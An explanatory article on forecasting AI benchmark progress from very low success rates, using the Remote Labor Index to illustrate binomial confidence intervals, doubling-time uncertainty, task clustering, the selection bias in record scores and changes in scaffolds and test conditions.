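# Forecasting from benchmarks where AI models still succeed on only a few percent of tasks

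## What a score of a few percent can and cannot tell a forecaster

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of marking them, that researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, software bugs or whole pieces of paid work. Researchers mark a model's attempt at each task as a success or a failure, and the model's success rate is the share of tasks on which it succeeds. A model that succeeds on 6 of 240 tasks has a success rate of 2.5%. Forecasters mostly follow the record score, the highest success rate any model has reached by a given date.

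On many new benchmarks, the best model scores only a few percent, and people then ask how soon the top score will reach 50% or 90%. The first score shows that current models fail nearly all of the tasks. It gives no information about how fast scores will rise, and even the second and third scores give less than one might hope.

New benchmarks tend to start with low scores because their makers look for tasks that current models fail. They do this because a test on which the best models already score 95% can hardly separate those models from their successors, a problem known as saturation. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents the best model's 12% as a sign that its new benchmark is a "true frontier-level" test. According to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), the makers of APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law,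 used language models to refine their tasks and make them harder. A low opening score therefore partly reflects how the makers picked the tasks. If they keep the tasks that today's models fail, they will keep some that those models failed narrowly or by bad luck, and the next models may soon solve those.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a good case because scores on it started very low and have since risen a lot. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) built it at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, mostly to buy samples of their past work. They narrowed 550 initial projects, and a smaller number found elsewhere, to 240, which cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Each project consists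 of a written brief, the input files, and the finished work that a professional produced from them.

The median project took its human author 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and about $630. Brand and Burnham describe one of the ten public examples, which calls for a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it.

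Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that needs physical labour or contact with a client, work whose results take a long time to appear, and work that judges could not easily inspect in a web-based viewer. None of these filters depends on whether a model failed the project. Initial scores on RLI were therefore low more because of the kind of work and the strict marking than because projects were chosen for defeating models. However, Brand and Burnham point out that requiring output a judge can look at or listen to tilts the benchmark towards multimedia, where models were weak.

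Three human evaluators compare each piece of the model's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, so that "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. RLI's success rate, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, gives the evaluators' agreement as 94.4%. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because judges who rejected everything would agree 100% of the time, and at launch the evaluators rejected almost everything.

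This kind of marking is all or nothing, so an empty folder and a nearly acceptable animation both score zero. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows an engagement ring that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 designed from a client's brief. The paper rates the ring far above what earlier models produced, but still not good enough to accept. Such progress does not change the success rate.

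The scores that matter most for a forecast are these:

| Published | Model | Success rate | Projects completed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| 5–13 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| By 6 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| By 6 July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| By 6 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

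Scale Labs publishes percentages, and the counts are inferred from them. The percentages fit a total of 240 projects, not the 230 private ones that the makers say they use for scoring. A score of 2.5% is 6 projects out of 240, but it would be 5.75 out of 230.

The leaderboard doesn't date the February result, but Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, and by 13 February Brand and Burnham ranked it first with 4%. Two more scores lie between 2.5% and 4.17%: 2.92% for a later version of Manus (7 projects) and 3.75% for Claude Opus 4.5 (9 projects).

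Early reports of the July record gave a slightly higher figure than the final 15.8%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, an AI newsletter dated 6 July, reported 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the judges had been able to assess only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects is 35 successes, and the final figure implies that three of the remaining 22 projects also passed. The July models also had better tools and more time than the October ones, so the rise does not reflect improvements in the models alone.

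The November score of 41.3% is less well sourced than the others. The official leaderboard stood at 15.8% after its July update. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November with *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), by the industry analyst Hinchcliffe, takes the 41.3% from the comparisons Anthropic published. A developer's own launch figures deserve more caution than a table kept by the benchmark's makers. Still, 41.3% and the scores for two other models in the same comparison each match a whole number of projects out of 240, which at least suggests that the task set had not changed.

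### Odds, growth and intervals

A gain of 2.5 percentage points doubles the number of tasks a model can do if it starts at 2.5%, but raises that number by only 5% if it starts at 50%. Forecasters often switch to odds, which are successes divided by failures, or p/(1−p) for a success rate p. A model that succeeds on 6 of 240 tasks, or 2.5%, has odds of 1 to 39, or about 0.026. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is −3.66 at a success rate of 2.5%, zero at 50%, and +3.66 at 97.5%, so it is symmetric around 50%.

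A score grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, as in 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 20%. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. RLI's record rose from 6 projects to 38 in the 251 days up to 6 July 2026, which is 2.66 doublings, or one every 94 days. Hinchcliffe also gives a doubling time of roughly three months, but warns that a score with an upper limit may not keep doubling at that rate.

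Under exponential growth, a score that doubles each period rises from 2.5% to 5%, 10% and then 20%, but it can't keep doubling because no score can exceed 100%. Logistic growth accounts for this limit. In its simplest form, the odds of success, rather than the score, grow by a constant factor each period, and the score follows an S-shaped curve that levels off as it nears 100%. If the odds double each period, a score of 2.5% rises to 4.9%, 9.3% and then 17%. This is hard to tell from the exponential sequence when every score rests on a few dozen successes at most. Two periods later, the exponential curve is at 80% and the logistic curve is at 45%. Most of the difficulty in forecasting from low scores arises because the early data fit both curves, which then give very different forecasts.

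Even the early pace is uncertain. By February 2026, the record had risen from 6 projects to 10, a doubling time of about four and a half months. One more accepted project would have shortened that to about four months. Over the next five months, the record grew much faster than either estimate, doubling roughly every two and a half months.

Two kinds of range express the uncertainty, and confusing them makes a forecast look far too precise. One is a confidence interval, which here is a range for the true success rate a model would have over a very large number of similar projects. For 6 successes in 240 projects, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to about 5%. At launch, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* listed the top score as "2.50±0.00", above a note that the metric has no confidence interval, so the zeros should be read as a missing value. Other benchmark makers do publish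 a margin. For example, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists the leading model on APEX-Agents at 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. If a forecaster issues fifty 80% prediction intervals, about forty should contain the result. Prediction intervals are usually much wider than confidence intervals because they have to cover both the error in today's measurement and uncertainty about how the next models will perform. Adding thousands of tasks to a benchmark would shrink the confidence interval to almost nothing, but the prediction interval would keep most of its width.

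### Scores, dates and consequences

People who ask where a benchmark is heading may want to know what score a model will get on a given date, when the best score will pass some threshold, or what passing it would mean for real work. Answering these questions takes partly different evidence.

A forecast has to specify which model's score it predicts, because the best model, which sets the record, can be far ahead of the rest. In July 2026 Fable 5 had 15.8% and the runner-up had 8.3%. In the November comparison Fable 5.2 had 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 20.8%. Without the top model, the record would have been roughly half as high both times. Newer models also don't always do better. The Decoder notes that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.25%, near the bottom of the table and behind much older systems.

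The answer to a threshold question is a date, and a record can cross several thresholds on the same date because records move in jumps. The published RLI record stayed at 4.17% from February until the July update, which took it past 5%, 10% and 15%. Any forecast that gave those three thresholds different dates was wrong about the gaps between them, whatever curve it used. The date also depends on when somebody runs the test, so a model good enough to cross a threshold may exist for some time before anyone publishes its score. Scale Labs acknowledges that expert marking is slow and expensive, which makes it hard to test new systems often.

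Extrapolating benchmark scores does not show what a given score would mean for real work. In a report published by the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham expect gains on RLI and similar benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even very high scores would not mean that whole professions had been automated, because the tasks supply all the necessary information and involve no back-and-forth with a client. They expect people in these jobs to spend less time doing the work by hand and more time delegating and checking it.

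Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. One of them was Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on RLI. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result shows that a model with a record benchmark score can still fall short of what an employer expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why benchmark results run ahead of economic effects, including that benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

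Clients' requests and spending provide more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Trends in RLI scores could not have revealed these changes. Benchmark forecasts can answer the questions about scores and dates, but answering the question about work requires data like Upwork's.

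A forecaster starts by putting a range around the current success rate, then gathers earlier scores obtained under comparable conditions and fits more than one curve to them. Next, the forecaster considers what the headline percentage leaves out, such as near misses. The forecaster then checks the forecast against how fast scores on earlier benchmarks rose from a similar start and how accurately people predicted those scores at the time. The result should be an interval with a probability attached.

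## Measuring a success rate from a handful of solved tasks

To put a range around a score, statisticians usually treat the benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. The model has some true success rate p on the whole pool, and each task in the sample works like the toss of a weighted coin that lands on "success" with probability p. If the tosses are independent, the number of successes x in n tasks follows the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of every possible count:

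P(x) = n! / (x! (n − x)!) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

If a model solves each of n tasks independently with probability p, its expected number of successes is np. The standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically fall from that average, is √(np(1 − p)). A model with a true success rate of 2.5% therefore averages 6 successes on 240 tasks, with a standard deviation of 2.4. It solves exactly 6 about 16% of the time, 3 or fewer about 15% of the time, and 10 or more about 8% of the time. On RLI, Gemini 3 Pro completed 3 projects and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 10, but a gap of that size need not mean a large difference in ability.

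RLI's projects are not a random sample of all freelance work, so the binomial range applies to a partly hypothetical pool of projects that would have come through the same recruiting and filtering. The range also leaves out other kinds of error, such as wrong grades.

### Why the usual interval fails near zero

Until recently most developers published benchmark scores with no error bars at all. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged them to borrow the standard methods of experimental science. For a success rate p̂ = x/n, he recommended the textbook 95% interval:

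p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The square root in the formula is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in p̂. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For 6 successes in 240 tasks, the formula gives an interval of 0.5% to 4.5%.

The bell curve fits poorly near zero because a count can't fall below zero but can land well above its average. The formula also estimates the standard error from the observed score, so an unluckily low score produces an interval that is both too low and too narrow. With 3 successes in 240, the lower end of the interval is −0.16%. With no successes, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, which wrongly implies that the test has ruled out any chance of success.

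On a benchmark with 240 tasks, the formula's "95%" interval contains the true success rate 93.2% of the time if that rate is 2.5%, and 90.7% of the time if it is 1%. When the true rate is 2.5%, the whole interval lies below it in 6.0% of cases and above it in only 0.8%. A forecaster who uses the formula on low scores will therefore tend to understate what models can do.

Adding tasks does not reliably make the standard 95% confidence interval more likely to contain the true success rate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that when the true rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 tasks but only 79.2% of the time with 592. This is because the interval around a single success just reaches 0.5% with 591 tasks and just misses it with 592, and exactly one success occurs about 15% of the time.

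### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed score. It includes every p for which the observed count lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected count. Writing z for 1.96, the ends are:

(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

If a model solves 6 of 240 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 1.15% to 5.35%. At a true rate of 5.35%, the expected number of solved tasks would be 12.8 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so 6 would be 1.96 standard deviations below it.

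The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve. Its lower end is the success rate p at which x or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the p at which x or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. Software computes the lower end as the 2.5% quantile of the beta distribution Beta(x, n − x + 1) and the upper end as the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x).

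The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate is before the test, and updates it with the result. The Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½), and after x successes in n tasks it becomes Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). The interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile of the updated distribution. By convention, the lower end is zero when x is zero.

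| Method | 95% interval for 6 of 240 |
|---|---|
| Textbook (±1.96 standard errors) | 0.52% to 4.48% |
| Wilson | 1.15% to 5.35% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.92% to 5.36% |
| Jeffreys | 1.05% to 5.08% |

Wilson is a sensible default for reporting a score, because anyone can compute it from one formula. Clopper-Pearson suits cases where too narrow a range would do serious harm, since its coverage never falls below 95%, but its interval is usually wider than necessary. Jeffreys is convenient when the score feeds into a simulation of future scores, because it supplies a distribution of true rates to draw from. Brown and colleagues recommended Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 tasks. For larger tests they preferred the Agresti–Coull interval, a simpler relative of Wilson's, which at the 95% level amounts to adding two successes and two failures and then using the textbook formula. With 8 successes in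 244 tasks, that gives 1.0% to 5.5%, and the other methods' intervals differ from this one by much less than its width.

In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested methods of calculating intervals for a success rate, using a simulation modelled on language-model evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks) and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. The textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the observed results, also contained the true rate too rarely. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to the stated level at every size.

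Only about one in twenty of those simulated models had a true rate below 5%, so the 92.5% mostly reflects scores in the middle of the scale. Bowyer and colleagues also ran a version with the rate fixed at 95%, which is equivalent to 5% with successes and failures swapped, and saw much the same behaviour. This result and the exact calculations above make a solid case against using the textbook formula for low scores. Bowyer and colleagues do not dispute that the formula works on benchmarks with thousands of tasks, but they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and never noticeably worse.

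### When the model solves nothing

A score of 0% still puts a limit on the true rate. If the true rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 0 successes in 240 tasks, the true rate is below 1.25% with 95% confidence. This one-sided bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, so the upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is a little higher, at 1.5%.

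By the rule of three, zero successes in 20 tasks are consistent with a true success rate of up to nearly 15%, which was about the record score on RLI in July 2026. A score of zero also can't be used to calculate growth, because no number of doublings leads from 0 to 2.5%, and the logit of zero is minus infinity. A forecaster can replace the zero with a range from zero to 3/n, where n is the number of tasks, or wait for a first success.

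### From uncertain scores to uncertain growth

Forecasters care about the ratio between two scores more than about either score, and dividing one uncertain number by another makes matters worse. The usual approximation works with the natural logarithm of the ratio. For x₁ successes in n₁ tasks followed by x₂ in n₂, its standard error is:

√(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₂ − 1/n₂)

From October 2025 to February 2026, RLI's record went from 6 projects to 10, a ratio of 1.67. The standard error is 0.51, and 1.96 times that is 0.996. Raising e to that power gives 2.7, so the 95% interval runs from 1.67 divided by 2.7 to 1.67 times 2.7, or from about 0.6 to 4.5. The same calculation for later records, with doubling times in days, looks like this:

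| Record, in projects | Ratio | 95% interval | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 (100 days) | 1.67 | 0.6 to 4.5 | 136 | 46 to no growth at all |
| 6 to 38 (251 days) | 6.3 | 2.7 to 15 | 94 | 65 to 173 |
| 38 to 99 (126 days) | 2.6 | 1.9 to 3.6 | 91 | 68 to 139 |

In February 2026 the results were consistent with the underlying success rate doubling every six and a half weeks, but also with it falling. When an interval for the ratio of success rates includes 1, the doubling time has no upper limit, so growth is easier to understand as doublings per month, which can be zero or negative. By July the rate had clearly grown, but the doubling time, estimated at about three months, could still have been anywhere from just over two months to just under six.

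Most of that remaining uncertainty comes from the first score. The 6 successes contribute 88% of the variance (the square of the standard error) in the step from 6 to 38. Testing the July model on ten thousand projects would hardly have narrowed the interval, because the October model's score would still have been based on six successes. Only retesting the October model on more projects could have helped much.

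A curve fitted to such scores should therefore weight them unequally. In logits, the standard error of a score of x out of n is √(1/x + 1/(n − x)), which is 0.41 for 6 of 240, 0.18 for 38 and 0.13 for 99. A fit that weights each score by the inverse of its variance gives the November 2026 score ten times the weight of the October 2025 one. An ordinary least-squares fit to the logits weights all scores equally, so a few early tasks solved or missed by chance can tilt the whole curve.

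### Comparing models on the same tasks

The intervals in the table assume that the two models were tested on separate samples of tasks. But RLI's models worked on the same projects, which can make the comparison much more precise without extra testing. If an easy batch of projects raised both scores, the effect partly cancels in the difference between them. Miller shows that the variance of this difference falls by twice the covariance of the models' task-by-task results, divided by the number of tasks. The reduction is largest when the models tend to succeed on the same tasks.

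The uncertainty in a ratio of two low scores depends on how many tasks only one of the models solved. If there are b tasks that only the earlier model solved and c that only the later one solved, the standard error of the log ratio is √((b + c)/(x₁x₂)), where x₁ and x₂ are the total numbers of tasks each model solved. Suppose the July leader completed all 6 of the October leader's projects plus 32 more. The interval for the ratio then shrinks from 2.7–15 to 3.0–13, and the interval for the doubling time shrinks to 67–157 days. If the February model also completed those 6 and added 4, the interval for its ratio is 1.0–2.8 instead of 0.6–4.5.

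That last interval needs care because it depends on only four projects. If the two models were equally good, there would still be a 1/16 chance that all four projects separating them favoured the later one, so the result is suggestive at best. Pairing would not narrow the interval if the two models had no successes in common. Forecasters cannot tell from percentages alone how much the successes overlap, so it helps when benchmark makers publish results for each task.

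Without task-level data, a Bayesian comparison can still estimate the probability that the later model has the higher true success rate. Following the method of Bowyer and colleagues, one draws many possible true rates for each model from its posterior distribution and counts how often the later model's rate is higher. If the later model has 10 successes and the earlier one has 6, this happens in about five of every six draws.

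### How many tasks would be enough

The table shows roughly how many independent tasks a benchmark needs at different true success rates. The first column gives the number needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus half the rate (1.5% to 4.5% at a true rate of 3%), and the second gives the number for plus or minus a quarter of the rate. The last column gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a second model, tested on separate tasks, has twice the success rate of the first, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

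| True success rate | Within half of the rate | Within a quarter of the rate | To detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 | 6,100 | 2,400 |
| 3% | 500 | 2,000 | 780 |
| 10% | 140 | 550 | 210 |

How precisely a benchmark measures a success rate depends on the number of successes. Each entry in the first column corresponds to about 15 expected successes, and each entry in the second to about 60. A benchmark would need about 950 tasks to detect a doubling from 2.5%, four times as many as RLI has. RLI was too small to confirm a single doubling at launch, and became informative only once scores had risen several-fold.

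Miller concluded from a worked example that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions. He calculated that detecting a difference of three percentage points would take 969 questions, but he mistakenly used 1/9 for the variance of the paired difference. His own formula gives 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730. When success rates are near zero, it is also more useful to aim to detect a ratio, such as a doubling, than a difference in percentage points.

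### Trying each task more than once

Expensive tasks make large benchmarks hard to build, so an obvious alternative is to run the model several times on each task. How much this helps depends on where the variation comes from. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let B be the variance between tasks in the model's chance of success, and W the average variance between attempts at the same task. With R attempts at each of n tasks, the variance of the score is:

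(B + W/R) / n

Repeated attempts shrink only the second term. A score of 6 out of 240 from single attempts could come from either of two extremes. If the model solves six particular tasks every time and the others never, W is zero and repeats add nothing. If it has a 2.5% chance on every task, B is zero and ten attempts per task are as good as ten times as many tasks. B + W equals p(1 − p) in both cases, so a single run can't show which one is true.

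Repeated attempts can distinguish a model that always solves the same 2.5% of tasks from one that has a 2.5% chance of solving each task. After 32 attempts per task, the first would still have solved 2.5% of the tasks at least once, while the second would have solved about 56%. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 32 attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model succeeded on 21.6% of attempts and solved 56.2% of the tasks at least once. If every task had been equally hard for the model, it would have solved practically all of them within 32 attempts, so the tasks must have differed a lot in difficulty. Yet single attempts also missed many tasks that the model could solve. It solved one task only once in 32 attempts and another never, though zero successes in 32 attempts is still compatible with a true success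 rate of about 9%.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of variation for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the site LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs of each. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all passed or all failed about 80% of the time. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% for the one that varied most. In Miller's hypothetical example, where difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, repeats can reduce the variance by up to two thirds, compared with about a quarter for the median model here. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low randomness setting and a single benchmark, so repeats may help more in other tests.

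A common mistake is to treat repeated runs on the same problem as independent. With 99 problems and five runs of each, an analyst who treats the 495 results this way gets an interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems, because the five runs on each problem share that problem's difficulty. The same interval is about twice as wide as it should be for the score on these 99 problems, because the mix of problems is fixed.

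A forecast about freelance work in general should use the wider range, which includes the chance involved in which tasks the makers chose. RLI's own next score will be measured on the same 240 projects, so for forecasting that score, today's result is uncertain only because another run might turn out differently. That makes the starting point firmer, but extrapolating from it is still risky, because a trend based on six or ten particular projects depends heavily on how hard the next few are.

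Whether to add tasks or repeat attempts depends on their relative cost. Zhou and colleagues estimate that repeats become worthwhile once a new task costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt. Attempts on RLI are also expensive. The Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, not including pay for the human evaluators. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes repeating only some tasks and using disagreements between runs to bound the error. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this method produced intervals a median of 30.6% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

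### Tasks that resemble one another

The binomial model also assumes that success on one task carries no information about success on the next. Many benchmarks break this assumption by taking several tasks from one source, such as a single document or code repository. Survey statisticians measure the damage with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks per source, and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

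Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants generated from each template. The correlation between results on problems from the same template (ρ) was 0.74, so 100 problems from 10 templates gave only about as much information as 13 independent ones. With those 10 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 9.2 percentage points, against 2.7 for 100 problems from 100 templates, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, results on tasks from the same repository were much less correlated. For a typical system ρ was around 0.035, and taking 40 tasks from 2 repositories instead of sampling them at random raised the standard deviation by about a quarter.

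RLI might have a mild version of the problem. Its 23 categories average about ten projects each. If results within a category were as correlated as results within a SWE-bench repository, the design effect would be about 1.35, and the 240 projects would give as much information as about 178 independent ones. The Wilson interval for a score of 2.5% would widen from 1.2%–5.3% to 1.0%–6.0%. This is only an illustration, because six successes are far too few to estimate this correlation on RLI itself.

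A low score can make dependence between successes easy to see, because there are few enough to examine one by one. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra try to resolve open conjectures in geometry that the model had picked as promising. It resolved 9 of 87, or 10.3%, with a Wilson interval of 5.5% to 18.5%. But one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three, so there were fewer than nine independent successes, and an interval that accounted for this would be wider.

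Miller recommends "clustered" standard errors, which include the correlations within each source. On one reading test they were three times as large as the ordinary ones. This method works only with many sources. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that explicitly included the clusters had the right coverage on small tests. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark and widens the interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for scores based on single-attempt success. On SWE-bench, using results from three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using results from ten.

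### The best of many noisy scores

The record score on a benchmark is the one most likely to have benefited from luck. Suppose ten models all have a true success rate of 2.5% and each takes an independent 240-task test. On average, the highest-scoring model completes 10 tasks, which is more than 4%. With five such models, the highest scorer averages about 9. Testing more models therefore raises the record even if none of them is an improvement.

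Between RLI's launch and its July 2026 update, the leaderboard gained four models that completed 6, 7, 9 and 10 projects, the last of them Claude Opus 4.6. Their average success rate was 3.3%. On independent tests, four equally good models with that success rate would have an average top score of about 11, so the February record of 10 is no evidence that Opus 4.6 was better than the other three. Because the same projects were hard for all four models, their scores would be closer together than on independent tests, but that does not make the ranking more reliable. In July, Fable 5 completed 38 projects and the runner-up completed 20, a gap too large to attribute mainly to luck.

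Leaderboards often can't reliably order models with similar scores. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable, including the whole top three. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours in another public ranking were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

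A lucky first record score makes later growth look slower, and a lucky latest record makes it look faster. A lucky record also stands until another model beats it, so real progress in the meantime looks like a plateau. Forecasters can reduce this bias by estimating the trend from all the leading models' scores instead of only the records. They can also run the record-holder again and use only the second score, which nobody selected for being high. A second run on the same tasks removes the luck of the first attempt, but only new tasks will show whether the original ones happened to suit that model.

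## Building a series of scores that can be compared

Two scores can differ because of changes in testing, as well as luck and progress. Between tests, a benchmark's makers may change the software around the model, the time limit, the judges or the tasks, and any of these can affect the score even if the model stays the same. The slope of a line through such scores reflects both progress in AI and these changes. A forecaster therefore has to decide which scores belong in the series before fitting a curve.

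### Which models and which dates

Record scores are the natural series for predicting the next record, but they depend on one model at each date. Averaging all the models in each round of testing reduces that dependence, but the average then depends on which models the testers chose. RLI's launch round included weak agents such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 2 projects, while the July 2026 update covered only three of the newest models. Adding a few cheap models in July would have lowered the average and made the trend less steep.

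With thousands of models, a high percentile is a good compromise. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the best score developers can reach with a given amount of training computation. Because they found outliers in every model family, they used the 98th percentile, the level that 98% of comparable models fall below, instead of the maximum. A single outlier hardly changes that estimate. But they had about 7,000 models, whereas RLI's leaderboard has 15 entries, so its 98th percentile is practically the top score. On a small leaderboard, the second-highest score is a simpler check on how much the trend depends on one model.

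The estimated rate of progress also depends on whether scores are dated by model release or by publication. GPT-5 is dated 7 August 2025 on the Scale Labs leaderboard, but its RLI score came out 82 days later. Fable 5's score came out within about a month of the model's release in June 2026. From GPT-5's 4 projects to Fable 5's 38, the doubling time is about 11 weeks by publication date and 13 weeks by release date. A constant delay between release and publication wouldn't affect the doubling time, but here the delay shrank, so progress looks faster by publication date. Publication dates are better for forecasting what the leaderboard will show, and release dates for forecasting what models will be able to do.

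### Scaffolds, budgets and versions

A scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a procedure for working, can matter as much as the model itself. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, when it used the standard scaffold from the foundation that runs the benchmark, and 99.9% when it used a "Provider Adapter". The lower score came from a run at maximum reasoning effort, so a lack of thinking time does not explain it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher score. Anyone who compared that score with an older model's score on the standard scaffold could mistake up to 37 points gained from the change in scaffold for progress in the model.

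When scores are near zero, even a tiny difference changes the slope. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 on RLI with two scaffolds, and it completed 4 projects using a command line and 2 using a graphical desktop. A difference of two projects is too small to show that the command line was better, but starting the series at 2 instead of 4 adds one doubling to the growth measured up to any later score.

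Using the same scaffold for every model isolates the models' contribution, but an old scaffold may suit new models badly and so understate their progress. Using the best scaffold available for each model avoids this problem, but the trend then includes improvements in scaffolds as well as in models.

Budgets raise a similar problem, because the amount of work a model can do within a fixed limit changes over time. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at a lower price than Fable 5.1, with output up to 30% faster, so the same dollars and hours allow more attempts and corrections. Raising the budget makes the upward trend in scores even steeper, unless models rarely reach the limit.

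Sometimes the model itself changes but keeps its name. After a period of restricted access, Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with a new safety classifier that sent blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the new version scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. Its results on professional-services tasks hardly changed.

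Evaluators also disagreed about how to score refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a choice between counting a refusal as a failure and passing the task to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. When the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before launch, about 8% of the tasks in its index went to Opus 4.8.

### The Remote Labor Index update of July 2026

RLI's July update kept the same projects but changed most of the test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that at launch, the two standard scaffolds gave models one hour per project, and Scale Labs set a spending limit of $30. The desktop scaffold ran on Linux, which Photoshop and some other common design programs do not support. The command-line scaffold steered models towards a video generator that had trouble rendering text, so their videos had the same problem.

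In July the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project and supplied a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one. It ran each model in its developer's own coding agent, on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. It also raised the spending limit to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because of that model's higher prices.

The Center also added a worker-critic loop, in which one agent does the work and another opens the files, takes screenshots and checks everything against the client's brief. The worker then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. At launch, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupt, empty or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete. The critic should catch many of these failures by opening the files. Poor quality, which affected 45.6% of deliverables, is harder to fix.

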